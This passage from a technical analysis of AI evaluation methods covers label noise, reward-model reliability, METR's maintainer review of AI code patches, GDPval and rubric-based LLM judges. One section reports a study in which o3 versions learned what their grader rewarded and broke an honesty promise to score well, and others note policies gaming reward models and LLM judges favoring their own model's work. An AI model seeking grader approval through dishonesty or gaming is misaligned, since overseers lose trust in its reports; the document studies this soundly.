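Asonitis and colleagues' ceiling of .764 for the clean recordings has a similar problem. It is the share of listeners who sided with the majority on pairs with a clear majority. If fifteen people voted by tossing coins, an average of 60% of the votes would still fall on the winning side, and keeping only the clear majorities would raise that share. *UrbanAlign* (2026), a study of street images, repeats the error made with the long reports. Two random halves of its raters agreed 81.6% of the time about which place looked safer, and *UrbanAlign* treats its model's 81.8% as a sign that the task is solved. Each half of the raters makes errors, so the true ceiling could be higher.

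### Correcting for unreliable labels

When a reward model or an LLM judge is compared with noisy human labels, the noise makes it look worse than it is. The classical correction for attenuation divides an observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

For GPT-6 Astra in *InsightPro*, the observed correlation was .59, and a single expert's reliability was .57. If the .59 is a correlation with single experts, the corrected correlation is .59/√.57 = .78. If it is a correlation with the average of three experts, which has a reliability of .80, the corrected value is .59/√.80 = .66. Both calculations set the judge's own reliability to 1 rather than correcting for its noise, because that noise remains in the scores people use.

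Accuracy needs a different formula. If a label is right with probability q, and the predictor's errors are unrelated to the raters', then

measured accuracy − ½ = (2q − 1) × (true accuracy − ½)

Differences between predictors shrink by the same factor. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the true gap between two classifiers is ε, the expected measured gap is (2q − 1)ε.

If all the report pairs are equally hard, q is .921 for the majority of three, and the factor is .84. If some pairs are coin flips, true accuracy is defined only for the clear pairs, and the factor is their share of all pairs, .428.

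| Method | Measured accuracy | Corrected, all pairs equally hard | Corrected, clear pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric for all questions | 48.8% | 48.5% | 47% |
| GPT-5 choosing directly | 59.9% | 61.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5 writing a rubric | 60.8% | 62.8% | 75% |
| Trained generator | 65.7% | 68.6% | 87% |

The generator therefore either predicts all the pairs with mediocre accuracy (95% interval about 64% to 73%) or predicts the clear ones fairly well (about 78% to 96%). A developer needs to know which is true to decide whether to improve the model or collect better labels.

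The correction works only for random error. The generator was trained and tested on judgments from the same 16 raters, so it may have learned their shared mistakes. Matching those mistakes raises its measured accuracy, and the correction then raises it further. The corrected figures estimate how well the generator predicts these raters' usual judgments, which may differ from how well it identifies the better report.

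### Random flips and the number of labels

Noise in the training labels has a different effect from noise in the test labels. Write a preference as +1 if the first report is better and −1 if the second is. If a random error reverses the label with probability e, a true +1 has an average label of

(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

The signal is multiplied by (1 − 2e), while the spread of the labels stays about the same. Because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, keeping the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

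Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a result of this form for a method that trains a language model directly on preferences. They changed the training objective so that the flips cancel out on average, and showed that the remaining error is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2e) × √(k/n)

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this bound constant as e rises requires n to grow by 1/(1 − 2e)².

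If all report pairs are equally hard, a single rater is wrong about 17% of the time (e = .17). A researcher could ask for one vote per pair, or pay for three votes and keep the majority, which is wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = .077. The last two columns compare each plan with perfect labels.

| Plan | Wrong labels | Signal left | Pairs needed | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
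| One vote per pair | 17% | .66 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Majority of three votes | 7.7% | .85 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

Suppose 1,000 perfect labels would be enough. At 12.5 minutes per reading, collecting one vote per pair would take about 480 hours, and collecting three would take about 870. The single-vote plan needs 900 more pairs of reports than the three-vote plan, but an AI system can write those much more cheaply than experts can read them.

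Single votes have an even larger advantage if the disagreement comes from coin-flip pairs. The majority of three coin flips is still a coin flip, so the extra votes triple the reading without making the labels more accurate. Dorner and Hardt reach the same conclusion for test sets. They prove that, with a large enough budget, labelling many items once each is the best way to find the better of two classifiers, unless new items are expensive or the errors favour one classifier.

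A majority label also discards information, because a 2–1 vote counts as much as a 3–0 vote. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compared training on every vote with training on the majority. If the statistical model of voting is correct, the variance of the result is inversely proportional to the number of votes per item when training uses every vote, but only to the square root of that number when training uses the majority. In the paper's simplest model, three votes on one item are as useful as single votes on three items, which means that much of the cost of 4.2 comes from discarding the minority votes. If the model of voting is wrong, majority labels are safer.

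All these multipliers are based on the assumptions that raters err independently, that every pair has the same error rate, and that this rate is below one half. Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the trainer knows e, although in practice they tune it by testing several values. Estimating e from raters requires at least two votes on some of the pairs, so collecting only one vote per pair would leave no way to check these assumptions.

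### Experiments with noisy labels

Reward models often tolerate more random noise than the formula might suggest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of its training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. A random label matches the original label about half the time, so randomizing 50% of the labels reverses about 25% of them.

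| Random labels | Approximate share reversed | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | .804 |
| 50% | 25% | .757 |
| 75% | 37.5% | .722 |
| 100% | 50% | .532 |

Under the formula, training with 37.5% of labels reversed requires 16 times as many labels as training with none reversed, yet the score was only .08 lower than at 12.5%, probably because the training set had more labels than the model needed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that flipping labels, up to a point, barely changed reward models' performance, although it did change their confidence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that a trend seen with clean labels persisted when noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the theory predicts the trend under noise only with more comparisons. A set of 5,651 labels would have far fewer extra labels to make up for reversed ones.

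The harm to training also depends on which labels are wrong. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reversed labels in two ways. The trained models won fewer comparisons as noise increased when every pair was equally likely to be reversed, but the method still performed well when the reversals fell mainly on close pairs. Reversing a close pair does little harm because the two answers are almost equally good. If most of the disagreement about long reports comes from such pairs, an error rate of 17% overstates the damage to training.

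Adding more preference labels does not always improve a reward model much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a smaller starting set and gained almost nothing, while 290,000 pairs from a carefully curated collection were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model. If the unchecked labels had contained only independent errors, millions of them should have helped. They may have contained errors in the same direction, or comparisons that taught the model nothing new.

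*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared low-quality labels at 10 cents each with high-quality labels at $1 each. Buying only low-quality labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. More labels can make up for random error but not for bias, so bias matters more as the dataset grows.

### Errors that raters share

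Suppose that on some pairs the worse report looks more thorough, and 80% of raters prefer it. One vote is wrong 80% of the time on these pairs. The majority of three is wrong 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. Agreement figures would give no warning. (The section on AI-written research gives evidence that experts do share errors.)

A reward model trained on labels that favor thorough-looking reports learns to give those reports higher scores. More labels from the same population strengthen this tendency. The model can still do well on a test set if only a tenth of the training pairs are misleading, and even better if the test labels contain the same mistake.

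Training a policy, the model that writes the reports, makes the problem worse, because training reinforces the ways of writing that the reward model scores highest. If long reference lists raise the score whether or not they support the text, the policy will write longer lists. A flaw that affected a tenth of the original pairs can then appear in every new report. With enough labels, independent label flips don't create a consistent pattern for training to reinforce, because they favour one kind of report as often as another.

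The researchers who collected the 5,651 preferences knew of this risk. They randomized the order of the reports and hid which system wrote them, so neither could bias the labels consistently. They could only warn raters about length, formatting and the number of citations. To see whether the warning worked, one could compare how often raters chose the longer report with how often careful checking showed it was better.

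A reward model's good test score does not guarantee good behaviour from a policy trained on it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared a reward model trained on labels with errors to one trained on clean labels. The model trained on labels with errors was closer to the true reward on the kind of behaviour both had learned from, but further from it on the behaviour that a policy produced after training. Policies move towards behaviour that the original labels barely cover, and a test set drawn from the original data cannot show errors there.

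Asonitis and colleagues trained speech systems to raise a single automatic score that predicts listeners' quality ratings. The score rose towards its maximum, but other automatic measures and a human listening test showed that the speech had become worse. Training on an equally weighted average of several scores was less prone to this problem and tended to improve the speech.

The rubric generator has not had an equivalent test. When the researchers used it to train a report-writing system, the system's score on *DeepResearch Bench* rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 when GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. Another LLM judge assigned these scores, so the rubrics may have made the reports better for readers or only better at satisfying LLM judges. Having experts compare reports from before and after training would help to tell which.

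A policy can also learn to pursue the grader's approval directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewarded, then gave both the same task, which they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

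That study used an automated grader and did not involve errors in human labels, but it suggests a second way for shared error to affect a policy. A model that has learned what its grader scores highly could deliberately produce long reference lists, even on tasks where it had never been rewarded for them.

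## Code patches reviewed by project maintainers

Most coding benchmarks score code by running tests on it, without human raters. Tests show whether a change works, but project maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two standards in August 2025 and again in March 2026. In the second study, it also checked the maintainers' reliability by having them review code that their projects had already accepted.

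### Fifteen patches in August 2025

METR's *Research Update* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (bug reports or feature requests) from two large open-source projects. Each had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model's patches (proposed code changes) passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none ready to merge as written.

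Eleven of those 15 had also failed the tests, so the two standards gave different results for only four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job properly. Staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one. None of the four was ready to merge, but with so few patches, the true share of test-passing patches that were ready could be as high as 60% (the upper end of an exact 95% interval, which METR does not give).

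Each of the 15 patches had at least three of the five kinds of fault on METR's checklist, so a slightly more lenient reviewer would have reached the same verdict. But the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the code. They also did not apply the checklist to any human patches, some of which might have failed it even though the projects had merged them.

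### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The March 2026 study fixed most of these problems. METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in 12 Python projects. The human fixes for these issues changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study, so the patches were quick to check for long-horizon outputs.

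The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Much stronger models have appeared since. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get.

METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. This blinding matters because knowing the author can change the verdict. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers usually gave no reason for closing or flagging these pull requests, and that the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". But the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) did not treat AI authorship in itself as grounds for rejection, though people may be less even-handed with a real patch than in a survey.

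METR concedes that its maintainers may have guessed who wrote some of the patches, since AI code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember a patch the project had merged. Asking them to guess the author after each review would have shown how well the blinding worked. The maintainers also saw the same issue several times, because several models had attempted it. METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient from one round to the next, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 6 percentage points per round to a rise of 9 (calculated from the published standard error).

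For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection, which could be that the patch didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or worked but was badly written. Claude Opus 4 was accepted little more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures had shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality alone. A score that records only acceptance would miss this progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

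On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score. METR reports a headline gap of 24.2 points because it first divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, the share of already merged human patches that the maintainers accepted. The two gaps imply that about 58% of AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the division.

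### Reviewing merged patches again

METR mixed the AI patches with 47 human patches, a random half of the human fixes for the same issues. The projects had merged all 47, so they served as known-good items, meaning work of established quality used to check the raters. The maintainers accepted 32 of them.

Each patch had already passed review once when METR had it reviewed again. The 32% reversal rate doesn't isolate how much verdicts vary by chance from one day to another, because other conditions also differed. The second reviewer was probably often a different person, and the project's standards may have risen since the merge. The first reviewers could also run the project's automated checks and discuss the patch with its author, while METR's maintainers could do neither. Some of the merged patches may also have had real flaws that the first reviewer missed. If the maintainers recognized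 any of the patches, that would have lowered the rate.

Each explanation would need its own comparison. Having the same person review a patch twice would show the effect of chance, as with the report rankings. Restoring the automated checks for half the patches would show the effect of missing context.

The 68% also cannot be converted into a kappa, because every patch in the sample had been accepted the first time. If maintainers accept a share m of all patches on both occasions, and accept 68% of the previously accepted ones again, then

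κ = (.68 − m) / (1 − m)

This gives .54 if they normally accept 30% of patches, but only .36 if they accept half. To find out which applies, METR would have needed human patches that the projects had originally rejected. (The formula and these values are not in the study.)

Many of the reversals were close calls. Maintainers also estimated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% or more. Since they rejected 32% of the human patches, at least half of the rejected ones must have been rated that highly. Using 80% progress as the pass mark instead of acceptance reduces the raw gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Adjusting for the new baseline of 85% would reduce it to about 18 points (a calculation from the published averages). The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on how the study treats patches that need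 only small changes.

With 47 patches, the 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's standard error of 2.7 points for the headline gap doesn't include this uncertainty. Including it raises the standard error to about 4.3 points and widens the gap's interval from 19–30 points to roughly 16–33, which is still clearly above zero.

### Dividing by 68%

METR reasons that if maintainers accept only 68% of good patches, then an acceptance rate of 34% means that half the patches were good. This correction accounts for good patches that maintainers reject but not for bad patches that they accept.

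Suppose that a share g of the patches is good, and that maintainers accept good ones with probability a and bad ones with probability b. The acceptance rate is then

M = ga + (1 − g)b

Dividing by a gives g + (1 − g)b/a. Unless every patch is good, that equals g only when b is zero. Otherwise the corrected score is too high, and the right formula is

g = (M − b) / (a − b)

Suppose 50 of 100 patches are good, and maintainers accept good patches at a rate of a = .7 and bad ones at a rate of b = .2. They then accept 35 good patches and 10 bad ones, or 45% overall. METR's method would estimate the share of good patches as .45/.7 = 64%, while the full formula gives (.45 − .2)/(.7 − .2) = 50%.

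METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, so b matters only for the patches that passed. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed. The table, which is not in the study, shows what different values of b would imply.

| Chance of accepting a bad patch | Test-passing patches that are good | Gap between test score and share of good patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 24 points |
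| .05 | 55% | 26 points |
| .10 | 51% | 28 points |
| .20 | 41% | 34 points |

At about .21 the maintainers' two kinds of error cancel out, and the uncorrected gap of 34.9 points is right.

Maintainers accept some patches that need repair. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged AI patches and 5,044 merged human patches from the same projects, and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI patches. This ratio does not give a value for b, because a patch can be worth merging and still need a fix later.

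METR's data provide an estimate of b. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and accepted a patch on only one issue. METR treats this as a mistake by the tests, but it could equally be a maintainer accepting a bad patch. The estimate of one in 27 is weak because its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 18%, METR did not choose these patches at random, and patches that fail tests may be easier to reject than bad ones that pass. Including patches with a planted bug would have measured b directly, as the merged patches measured a.

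The assumption that failing patches are bad is also doubtful. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. The flawed issues make up 16% of the benchmark. Many of the tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If maintainers would have accepted 18% of the failing patches, the upper end of the interval above, METR's corrected gap would shrink to about 13 points.

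The correction also assumes that maintainers accept good AI patches as often as merged human ones. Contributors may have revised the human patches over several rounds of comments before the merge, so those patches may already have resolved objections that a good first attempt would still face. In that case, a is below .68 for the AI patches, and the correction is too small.

The choice of baseline also affects METR's estimate of the length of tasks that models can handle. Based on the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but that length falls to about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. The 8-minute figure appears to use uncorrected verdicts. If maintainers accept only 68% of good patches, about 73% of a model's patches must be good for maintainers to accept half of them, which is a stricter standard than passing the tests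 half the time.

### When the rater and the project coincide

The corrected gap differed widely between projects:

| Project | Maintainers | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points | 5.2 |

The difference between pytest and scikit-learn is too large to be explained by which patches were sampled. It could mean that pytest has stricter standards, that its issues tend to lead to solutions that pass the tests but are badly written, or that the one maintainer who reviewed its patches is harsh. Because the design is nested, with each maintainer reviewing only their own project, the study can estimate only the sum of the variance between projects and the variance between maintainers of the same project. Reviewing more pytest patches would make the estimate of that sum more precise but would not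 separate the two variances.

A maintainer who rejects many previously merged patches is probably severe, and a separate baseline for each maintainer would help a little to adjust for that. But 47 patches split among four maintainers is only about 12 each, and if one accepted 8 of 12, the 95% confidence interval for their acceptance rate would run from 39% to 86%. A low rate could also mean that the project's standards had risen since the patches were merged.

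METR calculated its intervals by resampling patches, so they apply only to these four maintainers and three projects. The conventional test in the emoji study has the same limitation. Treating the three projects as a random sample gives an average gap of 28 points with a 95% interval from −4 to 61 (a calculation not in the study), but three projects are too few for this kind of interval to be useful. All three gaps are well above zero, which is good evidence about these projects but much weaker evidence about the other nine in the benchmark.

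METR split the scikit-learn patches at random between two maintainers, so a difference between their acceptance rates would mostly reflect how strict each maintainer was, but the study does not report the rates separately. Even separate rates would not show how often the two would disagree about the same patch, because each patch went to only one of them. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a fundamental disagreement over a patch to the Qt software project. One reviewer approved the patch with a score of +2, and another blocked it with −2 because they wanted it to cover more. They argued for five days without agreeing, and the patch's author eventually abandoned it.

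A second maintainer per patch would have shown how much of the 32% rejection rate for merged patches depended on the individual reviewer. If each maintainer independently rejected a random 32% of merged patches, two of them would agree on .68² + .32² = 56% of those patches. If they rejected patches only for flaws or outdated practices that any current maintainer would notice, they would agree on nearly all of them. For Sphinx and pytest, a second maintainer would also have helped separate one person's severity from the project's standards. METR did pay maintainers a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly, but peers who rate a finished review are not judging the patch independently.

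Several independent reviews per item are feasible when the budget allows. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each suspect task in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and passed disagreements on for further review. They judged whether the tasks and tests were fair, which any experienced engineer can do after some training, but far fewer people can judge whether pytest should merge a patch.

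### Rubrics written by maintainers

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blind review with newer models. The closest successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) had maintainers of 36 projects turn their standards into task-specific rubrics, which took more than 40 hours per task. Tests and LLM judges then apply the rubric to each patch, and a patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

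Lu and colleagues also tested each rubric with two solutions written by the maintainer. One was deliberately wrong or incomplete, to see whether it would pass, and the other was valid but unusual, to see whether it would fail. These known-bad and known-good items address the two errors that METR's correction treats unequally. However, the same person wrote the rubric and the solutions, so a requirement that never occurred to them could be missing from both.

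A fixed rubric makes verdicts much less random because they no longer depend on a maintainer's mood, but it also turns any personal preference into a permanent rule. Other engineers and Cognition's researchers review each rubric, but each project's patches are still judged largely by one maintainer's standards. To measure how much the scores depend on the rubric's author, a second maintainer of the same project could write a rubric independently, and the same patches could be scored with both.

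On the harder tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted rubric scores, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's acceptance rates.

The benchmark also gives a reason to doubt that known-good items are all good. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Some of the differences may come from changes to the task, but Cognition writes that its reviews often found subtle errors in the merged code, including one security vulnerability. A maintainer who rejects a merged patch may therefore be right. Dividing by the re-acceptance rate would then count a correct rejection as an error and raise the AI's score.

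## Professional work products graded by people in the occupation

Tests can check at least part of a code patch but not a legal brief or a nursing care plan. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had experienced professionals compare AI work of this kind with human work. The team collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and concierges. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work of the professional who wrote the task. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average.

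The published results cover 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. The paper reports the average time a professional needed per task as nearly 7 hours in one section and 9.5 hours in another. The median is 5 hours, and the longest task took 100 hours.

Seven models attempted every task three times, and three professionals from the occupation compared each attempt with the human deliverable without being told which was which. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model and 13,860 in all. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the first one a rater did for a given task took 109 minutes. At one hour each and the minimum pay of $40 an hour, the study would have needed about seven years of full-time work and $550,000. (These totals are not in the paper. They are too high if the hour covers a ranking of several deliverables at once, which raters sometimes did.)

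### What a win rate measures

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human one. This figure estimates how often a professional would like the model's work at least as much as one particular colleague's. If that colleague's work was unusually weak, the model looks better. Having a second professional do each task would show how much human deliverables vary, but the study has only one human deliverable per task.

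A weak human deliverable had little effect on the ranking of the seven models, because all of them were compared with the same deliverable on each task. But it raised all their win rates, and the claim that models are approaching the quality of human experts depends on how high those rates are.

A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning work was. Other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better. A company could use those deliverables, but a win rate counts them as losses, the same as it would a wrong diagnosis.

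The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Every occupation supplies five tasks, so concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year in the US, count as much as software developers, who earn $239 billion. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy and cover only fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance. In terms of generalizability theory, the two benchmarks generalize to different universes of tasks.

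The models in the GDPval study are now well behind the best available, and OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article (2026). The best model scored 12% on GDPx when that benchmark came out in early November 2026. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7, on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. The gap between 12% and 75.5% reflects differences between the benchmarks more than differences between the models.

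### Sources of variance

Patwardhan and colleagues did not use generalizability theory or publish variance components. The table shows what someone with their raw data could estimate.

| Source | Effect on the win rate | Can the design estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| System | Some models do better work | Yes |
| Occupation | AI is better at some jobs | Only mixed with how strict that occupation's raters are |
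| Task | Some tasks suit AI, or have a weak human deliverable | Yes, but the two causes stay mixed |
| System by task | Models are good at different tasks | Yes |
| Deliverable | A model's three attempts at a task differ | Yes |
| Rater | Some raters lean towards the human or the AI work | Only if raters' assignments overlap and the data identify them |
| System by rater | Raters disagree about which model is better | Only under the same conditions |
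| Residual | A rater's reaction to one deliverable, plus momentary noise | Yes, but separating the two takes repeated ratings |

Lawyers rate only legal work and nurses only nursing work, so a low win rate in law could mean that AI is bad at law or that lawyers are hard to please. METR's study has the same problem with pytest.

Win rates also differ by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but 14% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the format may not explain the gap.

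Some errors could affect every comparison. Raters may have recognized AI work despite the blinding, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok's output sometimes included its name. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues add that "items were not randomized", but don't specify whether this includes the order of the two deliverables. Anand's LLM judges favored whichever answer came first, so the order should be random or balanced.

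### How often professionals agree

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict 1 if the rater prefers the model's work, 0 if the rater prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two raters' scores, so a tie and a preference count as half agreement. Agreement between two professionals averaged 70.8%.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which the paper attributes to their work being easier to tell from a human's. Part of that pattern would appear by chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two raters who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree on .125² + .875² = 78% of comparisons. For GPT-5, which won 39%, chance agreement is 52%. If raters agreed on GPT-5's work 70.8% of the time, kappa is (.708 − .524)/(1 − .524) = .39. The average of three verdicts would then have a reliability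 of .66, and reaching .80 would take seven raters. (The calculations in this paragraph and the next two are not in the paper and leave out ties.)

The same figures give GPT-5's overall win rate, which is based on 220 tasks, a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 4 points either way. The win rate for a single occupation is based on only five tasks, so its interval is about 19 to 29 points either way. The lower figure in each range applies if a model's attempts at the same task vary as much as its attempts at different tasks, and the higher figure applies if they do not vary at all. Both intervals are too narrow if a few people did most of the rating in an occupation. A ranking of occupations by win rate is therefore mostly noise unless the differences are very large.

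The review of GPT-5's losses is a check on the 70.8% rate. If that rate is right, a second rater would prefer the model's work in about 24% of the cases it had lost, and the reviewers preferred it in 23% of their ratings. However, the reviewers knew the first verdict, because one of their options was to disagree with the original rater, and they may have hesitated to overturn it.

### Replacing professionals with an automated grader

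Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader that runs on GPT-5. It reads the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. It agreed with a human rater 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less often than human raters agreed with one another.

The gap between the grader's agreement and the humans' is proportionally larger after subtracting chance agreement, which is about 50%. The grader is 16 points above chance and the humans are 21 points above, so the grader achieves about three quarters of the above-chance agreement that a second professional would. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's 65.7% also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which it often could not handle, for instance because they required internet access.

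OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes its automated grader as less reliable than expert graders and does not use it to replace them. Even if the grader agreed with experts as often as experts agree with each other, that would not be enough to justify replacing them, because an agreement rate counts errors without showing whether they lean in one direction.

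Suppose a model does 100 tasks and its work is really better than the human's on 50 of them. Every human rater gets 82% of comparisons right and errs equally often in both directions. The grader also gets 82% right, but all its errors favor the model. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Model wins among the 50 it deserves | Model wins among the 50 it does not | Win rate | Agreement with a human rater |
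|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 41 | 9 | 50% | 70% |
| Automated grader | 50 | 18 | 68% | 70% |

The grader and a human rater agree equally often with another human rater, but the win rate measured with the grader is 18 points too high. Grading more tasks would not correct this error. Taking the majority vote of three human raters raises their accuracy from 82% to 91%, but running the grader three times would repeat the same errors.

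If the grader overrated all models equally, its ranking of them could still be right. A grader that favors only some models adds a system-by-rater interaction, and using a single grader leaves no way to average it out. GDPval shows some sign of this. Its automated grader came closest to human levels of agreement on models from other companies and did worse on capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. Lower agreement alone doesn't show that the grader overrated OpenAI's models. Comparing its win rate for each model with the human win rate would show whether it did.

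A fair test of whether the grader can replace a professional would also compare both the grader and a professional with the majority judgment of several other professionals. Agreement with one rater at a time understates how good a grader can be, for the reason given in the discussion of noise ceilings.

### Whose agreement rubrics improved in LH-Bench

Rubrics are the usual way to make raters more consistent. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) reports a kappa of .60 with rubrics written by experts and .46 with rubrics written by a model. Both figures measure agreement among three LLM judges and involve no human verdicts. The judges scored 92 attempts by AI agents to turn design files into working web pages.

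| Pair of LLM judges | Eight rubrics by a model | Four rubrics by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | .44 | .65 |
| Gemini and GPT | .31 | .52 |
| Claude and GPT | .63 | .64 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from Gemini moving closer to the other two. The comparison also changed the number of rubrics and what they covered, so it can't isolate the effect of expert authorship.

The gain plausibly came from the experts writing criteria that a judge can check in the agent's log, such as whether the agent saved the design's colors and fonts in a file before building anything. Even so, kappa was .67 for whether the page builds and only .34 for how well the agent organized its components, which takes more judgment.

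Judges that were more consistent still did not agree with the human expert. One front-end specialist compared 135 pairs of the finished pages, and kappa between the specialist and the LLM judges on individual attempts was .08 for the pages and .06 for the agents' working process. The specialist was the study's only expert but was self-consistent, with only 4.2% of preferences forming a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), compared with 25% for random choices among three. Gupta and Chandwani stress that the expert and the judges both ranked Gemini's agent last, but two random rankings of three agents would put the same agent last a third of the time.

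Their second set of tasks, on educational videos and presentations, shows that a judge can be accurate about one system and wrong about another. Human experts made 275 comparisons, and an LLM judge scored the same work.

| Agent | Win rate, human experts | Win rate, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81.5% | 69.0% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 34.2% | 47.8% |

The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that powered the Gemini agent. Its score for Codex was within about a point of the experts' score, but its score for the Gemini agent was nearly 14 points higher than theirs. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that it gave too much weight to polish. It may instead have favored its own style, although when Gemini judged the web-page work, it ranked the Gemini agent last, as the other two judges did.

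### Agreement near zero on financial filings

A rubric does not guarantee agreement among people either. Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had five models answer ten questions about each of 21 annual reports from large technology companies. Five trained raters used a standard rubric to score the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. The raters, whom Mohsin calls experts, had backgrounds in engineering and language processing and were not financial analysts. The answers were short, so this is not a long-horizon task.

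Krippendorff's alpha, calculated separately for each model and quality, ranged from −.07 to .13, and five of the 25 values were negative. A negative value means that raters agreed less than they would by chance. Small samples are a simpler explanation for this than raters having opposite standards.

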